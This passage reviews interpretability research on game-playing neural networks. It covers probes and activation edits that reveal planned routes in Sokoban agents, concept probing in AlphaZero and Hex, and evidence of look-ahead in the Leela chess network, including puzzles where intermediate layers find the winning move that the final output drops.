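An encoder turns the board into a stack of grids. Three recurrent layers then update their own stacks in turn, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. The recurrent state keeps the layout of the board. The filters span 3×3 squares, so information mostly travels one square per update, although a pooled summary of each layer also reaches the whole board at once. After 250 million training steps on a set of 900,000 levels, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen.

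### Present facts and future facts

Present facts describe the current board, such as where the walls, boxes and targets are. Bush and colleagues' agent receives a code for each square that marks it as one of seven things, such as a wall, an empty target or a box on a target, so a probe could read these facts from the observation without error. Finding them in the activations shows only that the network has kept them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a similar agent does keep them. A single channel in its last layer marked the targets with an F1 of 0.98.

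Future facts describe what the agent will do. Bush and colleagues probed for two at every square. The first, described earlier, is the direction of the next box push off the square. The second is the direction of the agent's next approach to the square, or NEVER if the agent will not step there again. These facts depend on the agent's behaviour, so the same board can have different labels for different agents. A probe on the observation would have to model both the puzzle and the agent's habits.

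Decoding a future fact is therefore better evidence that the network has computed something than decoding a present fact. It can also reveal more about the present than probing for present facts directly. If the decoded pushes start at a box, bend around the walls and end at a target, the network has very probably registered all three, because it would need them to compute the route.

The decoded pushes usually do look like this. The table shows the macro F1 of the probes, averaged over the four directions and NEVER.

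| Future fact | Probe | Observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1×1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's next approach | 3×3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Next box push | 1×1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Next box push | 3×3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The 1×1 observation baseline is very weak. It receives one of seven codes for a square, so it can give at most seven answers, and it never predicted a move up, down or left. The 3×3 baseline is fairer, and probes on the activations still do much better. But no linear probe on the observation can compute a route around a wall, so the gap shows that the network has done some relevant computation, but not how much. An untrained DRC would have been a useful additional baseline.

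Bush and colleagues also tested whether the same agent encodes its plan as a list of actions, by training whole-layer probes to predict its move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1×1 probes but did only slightly better than the observation baseline. The network seems to encode its plan as a map of routes that doesn't specify when to follow each one.

### Routes that improve before the agent moves

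If the network builds its routes step by step, extra computation should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' macro F1 rose over these passes, so the decoded routes became better predictions of what the agent eventually did.

They also designed levels in which the agent starts beside a box that is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, two steps of standing still when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen.

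The decoded routes suggest why extra time helps. In the fourteen-square examples, the agent's route at first ran straight into the nearby box. During the extra steps, another part of the route extended back along the corridor from the far box. When it reached the entrance, the decoded plan changed to pushing the nearby box out of the way. When the agent failed without extra time, the network had probably detected the far box but had not yet connected it to the next move.

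### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the decoded routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for NEVER to the activations for the squares on the short route, and the direction for the required move to those for the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

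| Layer edited | Agent routes, probe directions | Agent routes, random directions | Box routes, probe directions | Box routes, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result in the last layer is the clearest. For agent routes, the success rate of random directions in that layer had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across the five sets tested. Some random edits must have worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance of the short route can send the agent the other way. The edits worked less well without the NEVER directions, especially for agent routes, so the agent's own path seems to depend heavily on which squares the network has marked to avoid.

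In the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the edit added a direction to only the first square of the long route, but the probes then decoded a plan that followed that route. The network must have filled in the rest.

### Changing the board

Levels unlike those in training can show which facts about the current state the decoded routes depend on. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the decoded route changed to a longer one around the wall in all five examples they show. This is good evidence that the network registered the wall as an obstacle, even though walls never appear partway through a level in training.

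Removing a wall to open a shorter route had less consistent effects. The decoded plan switched to the shorter route in three of five examples and did not change in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. Another possibility is that the recurrent state still represented the removed wall. A probe for the square's current contents would help test this. If it decoded an empty square, the network would have encoded the change without using it to improve the route.

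The agent trained only on levels with four boxes, but the probes also decoded routes from boxes to targets in levels with five or six. They did so even when the researchers removed the agent from the board, which makes NEVER the correct label for every square because nothing can push the boxes. The probed activations therefore seem to encode possible routes for the boxes rather than predictions of the agent's behaviour, though the two normally match. In some of these levels the decoded plan later vanished, and Bush and colleagues could not explain why.

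### Fifty steps ahead on harder levels

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent with the same layout for 2 billion steps. Its network often encodes where a box will go long before the agent touches it. On difficult levels, a probe for box directions detected at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe's F1 score, which unlike that figure accounts for false alarms, was 0.86.

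Taufeeque and colleagues changed the decoded direction at one square and checked whether the box or agent then moved that way. Steering was harder here than in the specially built levels.

| Edited fact | Average success | Success in at least one alternative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The second column uses a looser criterion, counting a case as a success if any of three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock. The box edits often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. An edit to one square leaves the rest of the old route in place, and the agent usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped. The network may therefore have corrected the edits that failed, but the low score for agent directions suggests that this agent relies mainly on its box routes.

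The decoded plans also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and looks aimless. Most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the F1 of the decoded plan was 51 per cent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at similar times when the agent wasn't circling. The plan then improved faster during the circle, by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 when the agent wasn't circling. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that most circles give the network time to finish its plan.

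### Routes without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could often read the same trained network's routes without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and sorted them by what they seemed to track.

| What the channels track | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
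| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| A mixture of future moves | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing they could identify | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. A high value at a square in a box-right channel, for example, means that a box there will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first has happened. Bush and colleagues' label records only the next push from a square, so it misses the second push.

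To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to all the path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

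Directly editing box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes were less effective for steering because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the future moves.

### How one box's path grows and shrinks

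The filters that connect path channels show how the network builds a route. Consider the channel for pushes to the right along one row, and let r(x) be its activation at column x. Leaving out the gates that limit and combine these values, the update is roughly

r′(x) = a·r(x−1) + b·r(x+1) + s(x)

where a and b are positive weights and s(x) is the contribution from what is on the board. A box pushed right from column x−1 arrives at column x, so the first term extends a route forward from the box. The second extends a route backward from the target.

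Suppose the box is in column 2 and the target in column 6. Activation first appears in column 2, where the box is, and column 5, from which a push would land the box on the target. One update later, it has spread to columns 3 and 4, joining the two halves of the route. The same update would also spread activation to columns 1 and 6, but negative contributions from the input and from channels that mark the target cancel it. Other filters let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These filters are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

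Walls contribute negative values, and the same filters spread these back along a route. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20×20 level with one box. One route grew forward from the box while another grew backward from the target. The backward route reached a junction where it could go straight up or turn left. It went straight because the weights for continuing straight are stronger, and the channel for that direction suppressed the left turn. It then met a wall, turned, and continued until it hit a second wall.

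The second wall produced a strong negative activation, which spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction. The other branch could then grow, and it eventually joined the route from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the dead-end branch remained and the network's path for the box went straight through the wall. This is strong evidence that the network represents walls as obstacles, because reversing the wall's effect on the activations produced the mistake we would expect if the wall weren't there.

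The researchers repeated the edit on 512 levels, in places where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. Negative activations in the short-term channels also resolve competition between directions, which may partly explain the lower figure.

The account also led to a fix. The agent failed on boards much larger than those in training because long routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the recurrent state by 1.2 let it solve winding levels of up to 25×25 squares. Before the change, it had failed on all winding levels larger than 15×15.

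### Is this planning?

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible action sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. There is good evidence that the DRC forms routes and acts on them, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. Bush and colleagues show decoded plans changing when a route is impossible or when two boxes are heading for the same target, but these are selected examples from levels they designed by hand.

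In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not explicitly compare plans. They found no signal for the value of each plan and no sign of two complete plans at once. However, in the 2025 study, when a level had two equally good routes, both appeared in the path channels. The route with slightly stronger activations then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active.

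The network selects between routes, but it doesn't seem to measure how good they are. Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's recurrent state so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route each had two squares left to complete, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. Although the training reward penalizes every step, the network's usual preference for short routes comes from completing them sooner.

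Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They treat the path activations as a learned measure of value, since targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them. The label seems reasonable if generating routes and discarding bad ones is enough to count as optimization, but it would be harder to defend if optimization requires comparing outcomes by how desirable they are. Their explanation also doesn't cover how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen route.

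The routes represented in the agent's activations depend on the boxes, targets and walls, and changing those routes changes what the agent does. For understanding what the agent registered, this matters more than whether constructing the routes counts as planning.

### Other networks

These findings hold across several trained agents. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and similar filters in four more DRC agents trained from different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues decoded the same facts about the future from a DRC with one layer and nine passes per move, and from one with nine layers and a single pass. Editing the activations using the probes' directions also redirected both agents.

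Recurrence isn't necessary either, since both teams could also decode plans from residual networks, which pass the board through many convolutional layers and keep no memory between moves. In Bush and colleagues' version, the 1×1 probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth of 24 layers, and those for the agent's approach until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network works out the box routes first and then how the agent should carry them out. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, a probe on all layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5 per cent. The plan didn't improve over successive moves, because the network had to compute it again each time.

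However, all these networks play Sokoban and have layers laid out like the board. Sokoban suits this design unusually well, because a push affects only nearby squares and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. Researchers have also tested chess networks for look-ahead, and in chess a piece can affect the far side of the board in one move. If a network had no grid, researchers would not know in advance which activations belong to which square, so they could not use a 1×1 probe or search for path channels in the same way.

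## What can be read from chess-playing networks?

Many of the facts researchers look for in chess networks involve several squares and moves. For example, whether a bishop's attack on a king matters may depend on a capture two moves later. Some of these facts, such as whether a king is safe, have no exact definition.

### A network trained to predict a search

AlphaZero's network has the usual policy and value outputs, and its value predicts the result of the game. During play, a separate procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations, using the policy to guide which moves it tries and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the search ran 800 simulations before each move.

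AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the move probabilities from the search, and the value estimate to match the game's final result. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better training data. The policy therefore learns to give answers immediately that took the search hundreds of simulations to find. McGrath and colleagues probed the network without the search.

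Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the same design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version whose network learned from an earlier Leela model's search results. The network was trained to predict which moves a search would favour and never played for reward during training, so it is an agent only in a loose sense.

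Leela was trained to predict the output of a search that looks ahead, so finding look-ahead in its activations doesn't show that reward alone can produce it, whereas the Sokoban results do. A bad move by Leela also isn't necessarily a failure at the task it was trained on, because it may have correctly predicted a mistake by the search.

### When and where chess concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues probed for the terms of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 other concepts that they programmed themselves. They plotted the probe scores for each concept by layer and stage of training, with the raw input and the untrained network as baselines. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

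| Concept | How well linear probes decoded it |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces each player has | Easily, even from the input |
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten layers in the trained network |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the trained network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
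| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Poorly, even in the best layer |

Many scores began to rise about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, around the time AlphaZero started to favour standard openings. In the trained network, the scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The later layers may be choosing a move, or computing something that none of the concepts describe.

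The result for checkmate threats suggests that the network looks ahead a little, because whether a threat exists depends on what the opponent's possible moves would do. But a queen beside an exposed king is a good clue to a mating threat, and a probe could score fairly well from such clues without the network working out the mate. McGrath and colleagues also decomposed the activations without using labels, and in the third layer they found a pattern that seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

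McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. As a separate test, they asked whether AlphaZero's value output varies with human concepts. They predicted it from six Stockfish terms:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c lists the six scores for a position, w their weights and b a constant, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Material gained a clear weight after 2,000 training steps, while the weights for king safety, mobility and threats rose substantially only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended up with a weight near zero, which fits its disappearance from the later layers. However, this regression uses scores computed from the board, not from AlphaZero's activations. It shows that positions with safer kings tend to get higher values, but not that the signal a probe reads is what raises them.

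### What it means to register king safety

Stockfish's score for king safety comes from a formula that its programmers wrote. A probe that predicts the score well might be reading the network's own measure of danger to the king, or it might be computing the score from simpler facts in the activations.

A probe for danger to the king can score lower on a network that responds to danger than on one that doesn't. Suppose the probe's target is a formula that adds the number of attackers near the king to the number of pawns missing from in front of it, and that the two numbers are independent and have equal variance. One network computes its own measure of danger from the attackers alone and uses it to decide when to defend. A probe on that measure gets an r² of 0.5. A second network carries both numbers but never combines them or uses them to judge danger. A probe on this network gets an r² of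 1 because it can add the numbers itself.

An apparent probe error can also mean that the network has information Stockfish's evaluation formula lacks. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such exchanges, because the engine's search looks further ahead when pieces are being traded. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so it is more useful for its network to take the capture into account.

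Some evidence on king safety doesn't depend on Stockfish's formula. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the probing results. The network from step 64,000 won 79 of 100 games against the one from step 32,000, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the networks differed mainly in how well they evaluated king safety, and that the earlier one underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. He also found the later network somewhat stronger in every respect, so the results can't isolate the effect of king safety.

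The probes, the value output and Kramnik's judgement together make it likely that AlphaZero became more sensitive to danger to the king, but they do not show that it represented king safety as Stockfish defines it. A better test would use pairs of positions that get the same score from Stockfish's king-safety formula but differ in whether a deep search finds a winning attack. If the activations distinguish them, the network has information about the danger itself. Researchers could then edit that information and see whether the network defends its king.

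Changing the board instead of the activations is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacker. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check, so the experimenter can't change one fact without changing the other. Different sets of examples of a concept can also lead to inconsistent conclusions, according to evidence cited in an early version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on AlphaZero.

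### Concepts in Hex, encoded and used

Labels are easier to define in Hex, where two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One basic pattern, the bridge, joins two pieces through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) tested an AlphaZero agent on nine such concepts at 21 stages of training, using a 9×9 board.

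They trained linear probes to detect each pattern, then trained control probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in one fixed way. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. For most patterns, the probes did clearly better on the real boards. They worked best in the last layers for patterns that would win at once if completed, and in the middle layers for patterns that would only help later.

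Lovering and colleagues also built 100 boards per concept to test whether the agent could use it. In the tests for useful patterns, the opponent attacked the pattern, and the agent had to respond correctly or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win. These tests are slightly too easy to show that it had learned separate concepts, because it could also pass every one by blocking an opponent who was about to win.

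The agent's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the agent first used the concepts through search, and its network learned them later. For an agent that searches, good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its network represents a fact, because the search may find the right move by trying it.

The agent was worse at recognizing dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in 25 per cent of the tests. A wasted move does no harm once the game is decided, which makes this failure less serious. It suggests that training may leave a fact poorly encoded if ignoring it rarely changes the reward.

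Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the decoded concepts cause the agent's moves. They could have checked whether the agent tends to mishandle a bridge on boards where the probe fails to detect it. Editing the activations would have been a stronger test.

Their network also learned much of the Hex board's layout, even though its architecture doesn't encode it. The network receives the board as a flat list of cells, with no indication of which are adjacent. By the 15th of 20 stages of training, the first-layer weights for each cell were nearly always most similar to those for its neighbours.

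### Looking for concepts that humans lack

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that humans have never named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such ideas by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it had explored. The researchers searched for a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the activations was higher at each step of the chosen line than in the worse lines. Such a vector might represent something that the chosen line increases. They reversed the comparison to find things that a line avoids.

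Many of these vectors could be meaningless or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final one about the best move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, they removed vectors that activations from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct consistently better than activations from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

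Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' total score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. This is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that without a comparison group it's hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just began to look for stranger moves. The network experiment has a similar problem. Training on examples of a concept also improved play in randomly chosen positions, and did so more than training on random positions, so the examples may have been generally instructive.

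Even so, the puzzles show why human labels can be a poor guide to what AlphaZero represents. In one, its plan was to sacrifice the pawn in front of its own king to gain space, although players usually put material and king safety first. A low score for king safety there would not show that the network failed to represent the danger. It may have represented the danger and still rated the attack as worth the risk.

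### Reading Leela's next move

A future move is a more exact label than king safety, and researchers can compare it with the move the network plays. Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads pass information between squares, and an attention weight sets how much one square receives from another.

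"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved, that a much smaller network did not, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move, so predicting two turns ahead means predicting the third move.

For each puzzle, they made a copy with one piece added, moved or removed. They chose changes that made the winning move bad but hardly affected the smaller network's choice, aiming to target whatever Leela had worked out that the smaller network had missed. They then replaced Leela's activations on the original puzzle, one square at a time, with those from the altered copy.

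The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in the late layers. In between, the third move's destination became unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1−p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding these three squares, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

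One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight between these squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

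The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on a square, the rook heads could help work out what the rook would attack from there. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect.

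Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination by comparing each square's activations with those at the first move's destination. It chose the right square in 92 per cent of puzzles, while the same probe on an untrained network did so in 15 per cent. Probing the smaller network would also have been a useful comparison, because it plays chess but misses these solutions.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that Leela uses information about its own future moves, at least in some positions. But the 92 per cent figure applies only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the single attention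 weight mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The results depended heavily on the kind of position. Patching the fifth move's destination square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece, and hardly any when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The third move followed the same pattern, which suggests that Leela handles near and distant moves in similar ways.

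The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its destination square had a small effect, and a probe recovered the move only slightly more often from Leela than from an untrained network. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore better read as the furthest Cruz could detect than as how far Leela normally plans.

Cruz could also decode the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the activations on their destination squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's squares. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square cannot reveal, or it may not need the opponent's move once it has found its own.

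Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. To look for alternatives, Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which Leela could plausibly choose either of two first moves, each leading to a different third move. Disrupting the third move's destination square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if each future move supports the first move that leads to it. However, each group contained only 36 to 111 puzzles, and Cruz cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

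In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found signs that Leela evaluates moves in parallel. They approximated its attention and other main layers with components in which only a few features are active at a time. This let them trace tactical considerations through the network and check them with interventions.

Similar methods can find chess concepts without starting from a predefined formula, such as one from a chess engine. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. These features respond to tactics such as forks and pins and are most active at the squares involved. Researchers still have to decide what each feature means. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a study of a single Maia-3 attention head that suppresses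 aimless knight moves.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela sometimes finds a correct move but then plays another.

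## Can a network represent the winning move and play another?

Leela's policy network normally outputs a move only after its last layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek read a move from every layer. They found puzzles in which an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the network plays a different one. Someone who saw only the final move would probably conclude that the network had not found the winning move.

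### A move from every layer

Their method, the logit lens, comes from 2020 research on language models. A transformer layer mostly adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so activations from the middle of the network have roughly the same format as those at the end. Researchers can therefore skip the remaining layers and send the middle activations straight to the network's output head, which normally turns the last layer's activations into an answer. In Leela, this gives a probability for every legal move. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzle itself.

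Leela needs an extra step because of how its layers rescale their activations. Each layer computes

h′ = LN(αh + A(h))

h″ = LN(αh′ + F(h′))

where h is the layer's input, A is what its attention heads add, F is what a small feed-forward network adds, and α is a constant of about 2.34. LN is a normalization step, which gives the activations a standard mean and spread and then applies learned scales. Activations taken from layer 8 have not been through the later normalization steps, so the output head would misread them. Sandmann and colleagues let them continue through the later layers but set A and F to zero there, which keeps the rescaling and removes everything else those layers would have contributed.

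Some versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. They would have been a poor choice here because the training penalizes the disagreements between early layers and the last one that the researchers wanted to find.

To check that the lens gives sensible moves, the researchers entered each layer in a tournament as a separate player. Layer 0 had an Elo rating of 609, layers 6 to 10 were rated about 1,000 to 1,080, and layer 13 (the second-to-last of 15, counting from 0) reached 1,670. The full network reached 2,268. Nobody trained the earlier layers to produce moves, so part of the gap may come from the lens decoding them poorly.

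### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle is forgotten if the correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Forgotten puzzles are a minority of Leela's failures. The network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten. The same pattern appeared in four other Leela networks.

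For a larger sample, the researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept those that met these conditions:

- The solution is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply, and is not mate in one.
- As in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, a much weaker network gives the first move a probability below 5 per cent and the opponent's reply more than 70 per cent.
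- Leela forgets the first move, but gives each of the player's later moves more than 50 per cent once the earlier ones are on the board.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Similar filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison. The last condition ensures that Leela can play the rest of the solution, so an inability to find the follow-up moves is unlikely to explain why it doesn't play the first one.

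In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next move. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, at several layers.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning queen capture on f1 | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Three other queen captures, all bad | 52.3 | 29.8 | 5.9 | 16.1 | 0.6 |
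| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The network plays the retreat to c8, which loses. The winning move already ranks first at layer 0, but this is little evidence that the network has found the mate. Queen captures have 98 per cent of the probability at that layer, and the bad ones together have more than the winning one. Layer 12 gives stronger evidence, because the winning capture rises to 88.3 per cent while the bad captures nearly disappear. Ranking first at some layer is therefore a loose criterion, and some forgotten puzzles may meet it only because early layers favour captures.

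### Did the network work out the solution?

To find out, the researchers repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used to show that Leela looks ahead in puzzles it solves. If the network had only guessed the winning move, its activations for the player's second move should have little effect on the first.

The researchers patched activations from an altered board into the original, one square at a time. As in solved puzzles, the third move's destination square was unusually important in the middle and late layers. In 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles tested, patching that square lowered the log odds of the correct move more than 95 per cent of patches to random squares did. The altered boards were chosen to make the correct move less likely, so patching some square was bound to have an effect, but the selection did not favour the third move's destination.

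They also cut the connection in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In the example above, this single change lowered the final probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. A more direct test is whether the correct move ranks first because of this connection. In 2,068 puzzles, patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13.

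| Attention weights set to zero | Correct move no longer first at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in layer 12 | 29.9% |
| The head's other 4,095 weights | 9.8% |
| The most heavily weighted of those others | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead connections in layers 12 and 13 | 44.4% |

In at least a good share of these puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first because of information about what would follow it. The true share is probably higher, since the information can also take other routes. But the correct move was often only narrowly first, with a median probability of 39 per cent, so a small disturbance could displace it.

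Probes recovered the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles, so those puzzles may be harder to probe. There is good evidence that look-ahead was working in forgotten puzzles, although its effects were somewhat smaller than in solved ones.

### What the value output adds

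The researchers played different moves in each forgotten puzzle and gave the network the resulting positions. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the solution highest. This shows that the network can recognize a good position once the move has been played, but it doesn't show that the network had already recognized the win when it chose another move.

In unsolved puzzles, the value output gave an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent before the solution move and 75.6 per cent after it. In solved puzzles, the average before the move was 63.0 per cent. In the mate example, the winning chance rose from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent after the solution move.

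A low value before the move doesn't show that the network missed the win either. Training taught the value output to predict results from self-play, so its prediction should depend on which moves the policy is likely to choose. If π(m) is the policy's probability for move m, and V(m) is the predicted chance of winning after it, the value of the current position should be about

V = Σ π(m) V(m)

For forgotten puzzles, this sum averaged 23.0 per cent, close to the 21.6 per cent that the value output gave directly. The policy gave the solution an average probability of only 16.9 per cent. The value would be low whether the network had not found the win or had found it but rarely played it.

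### The preference for safe moves

Sacrifices are over-represented among the forgotten puzzles. The solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers therefore suspect that late layers favour safe play.

They measured this with the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves change a score c on average:

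Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

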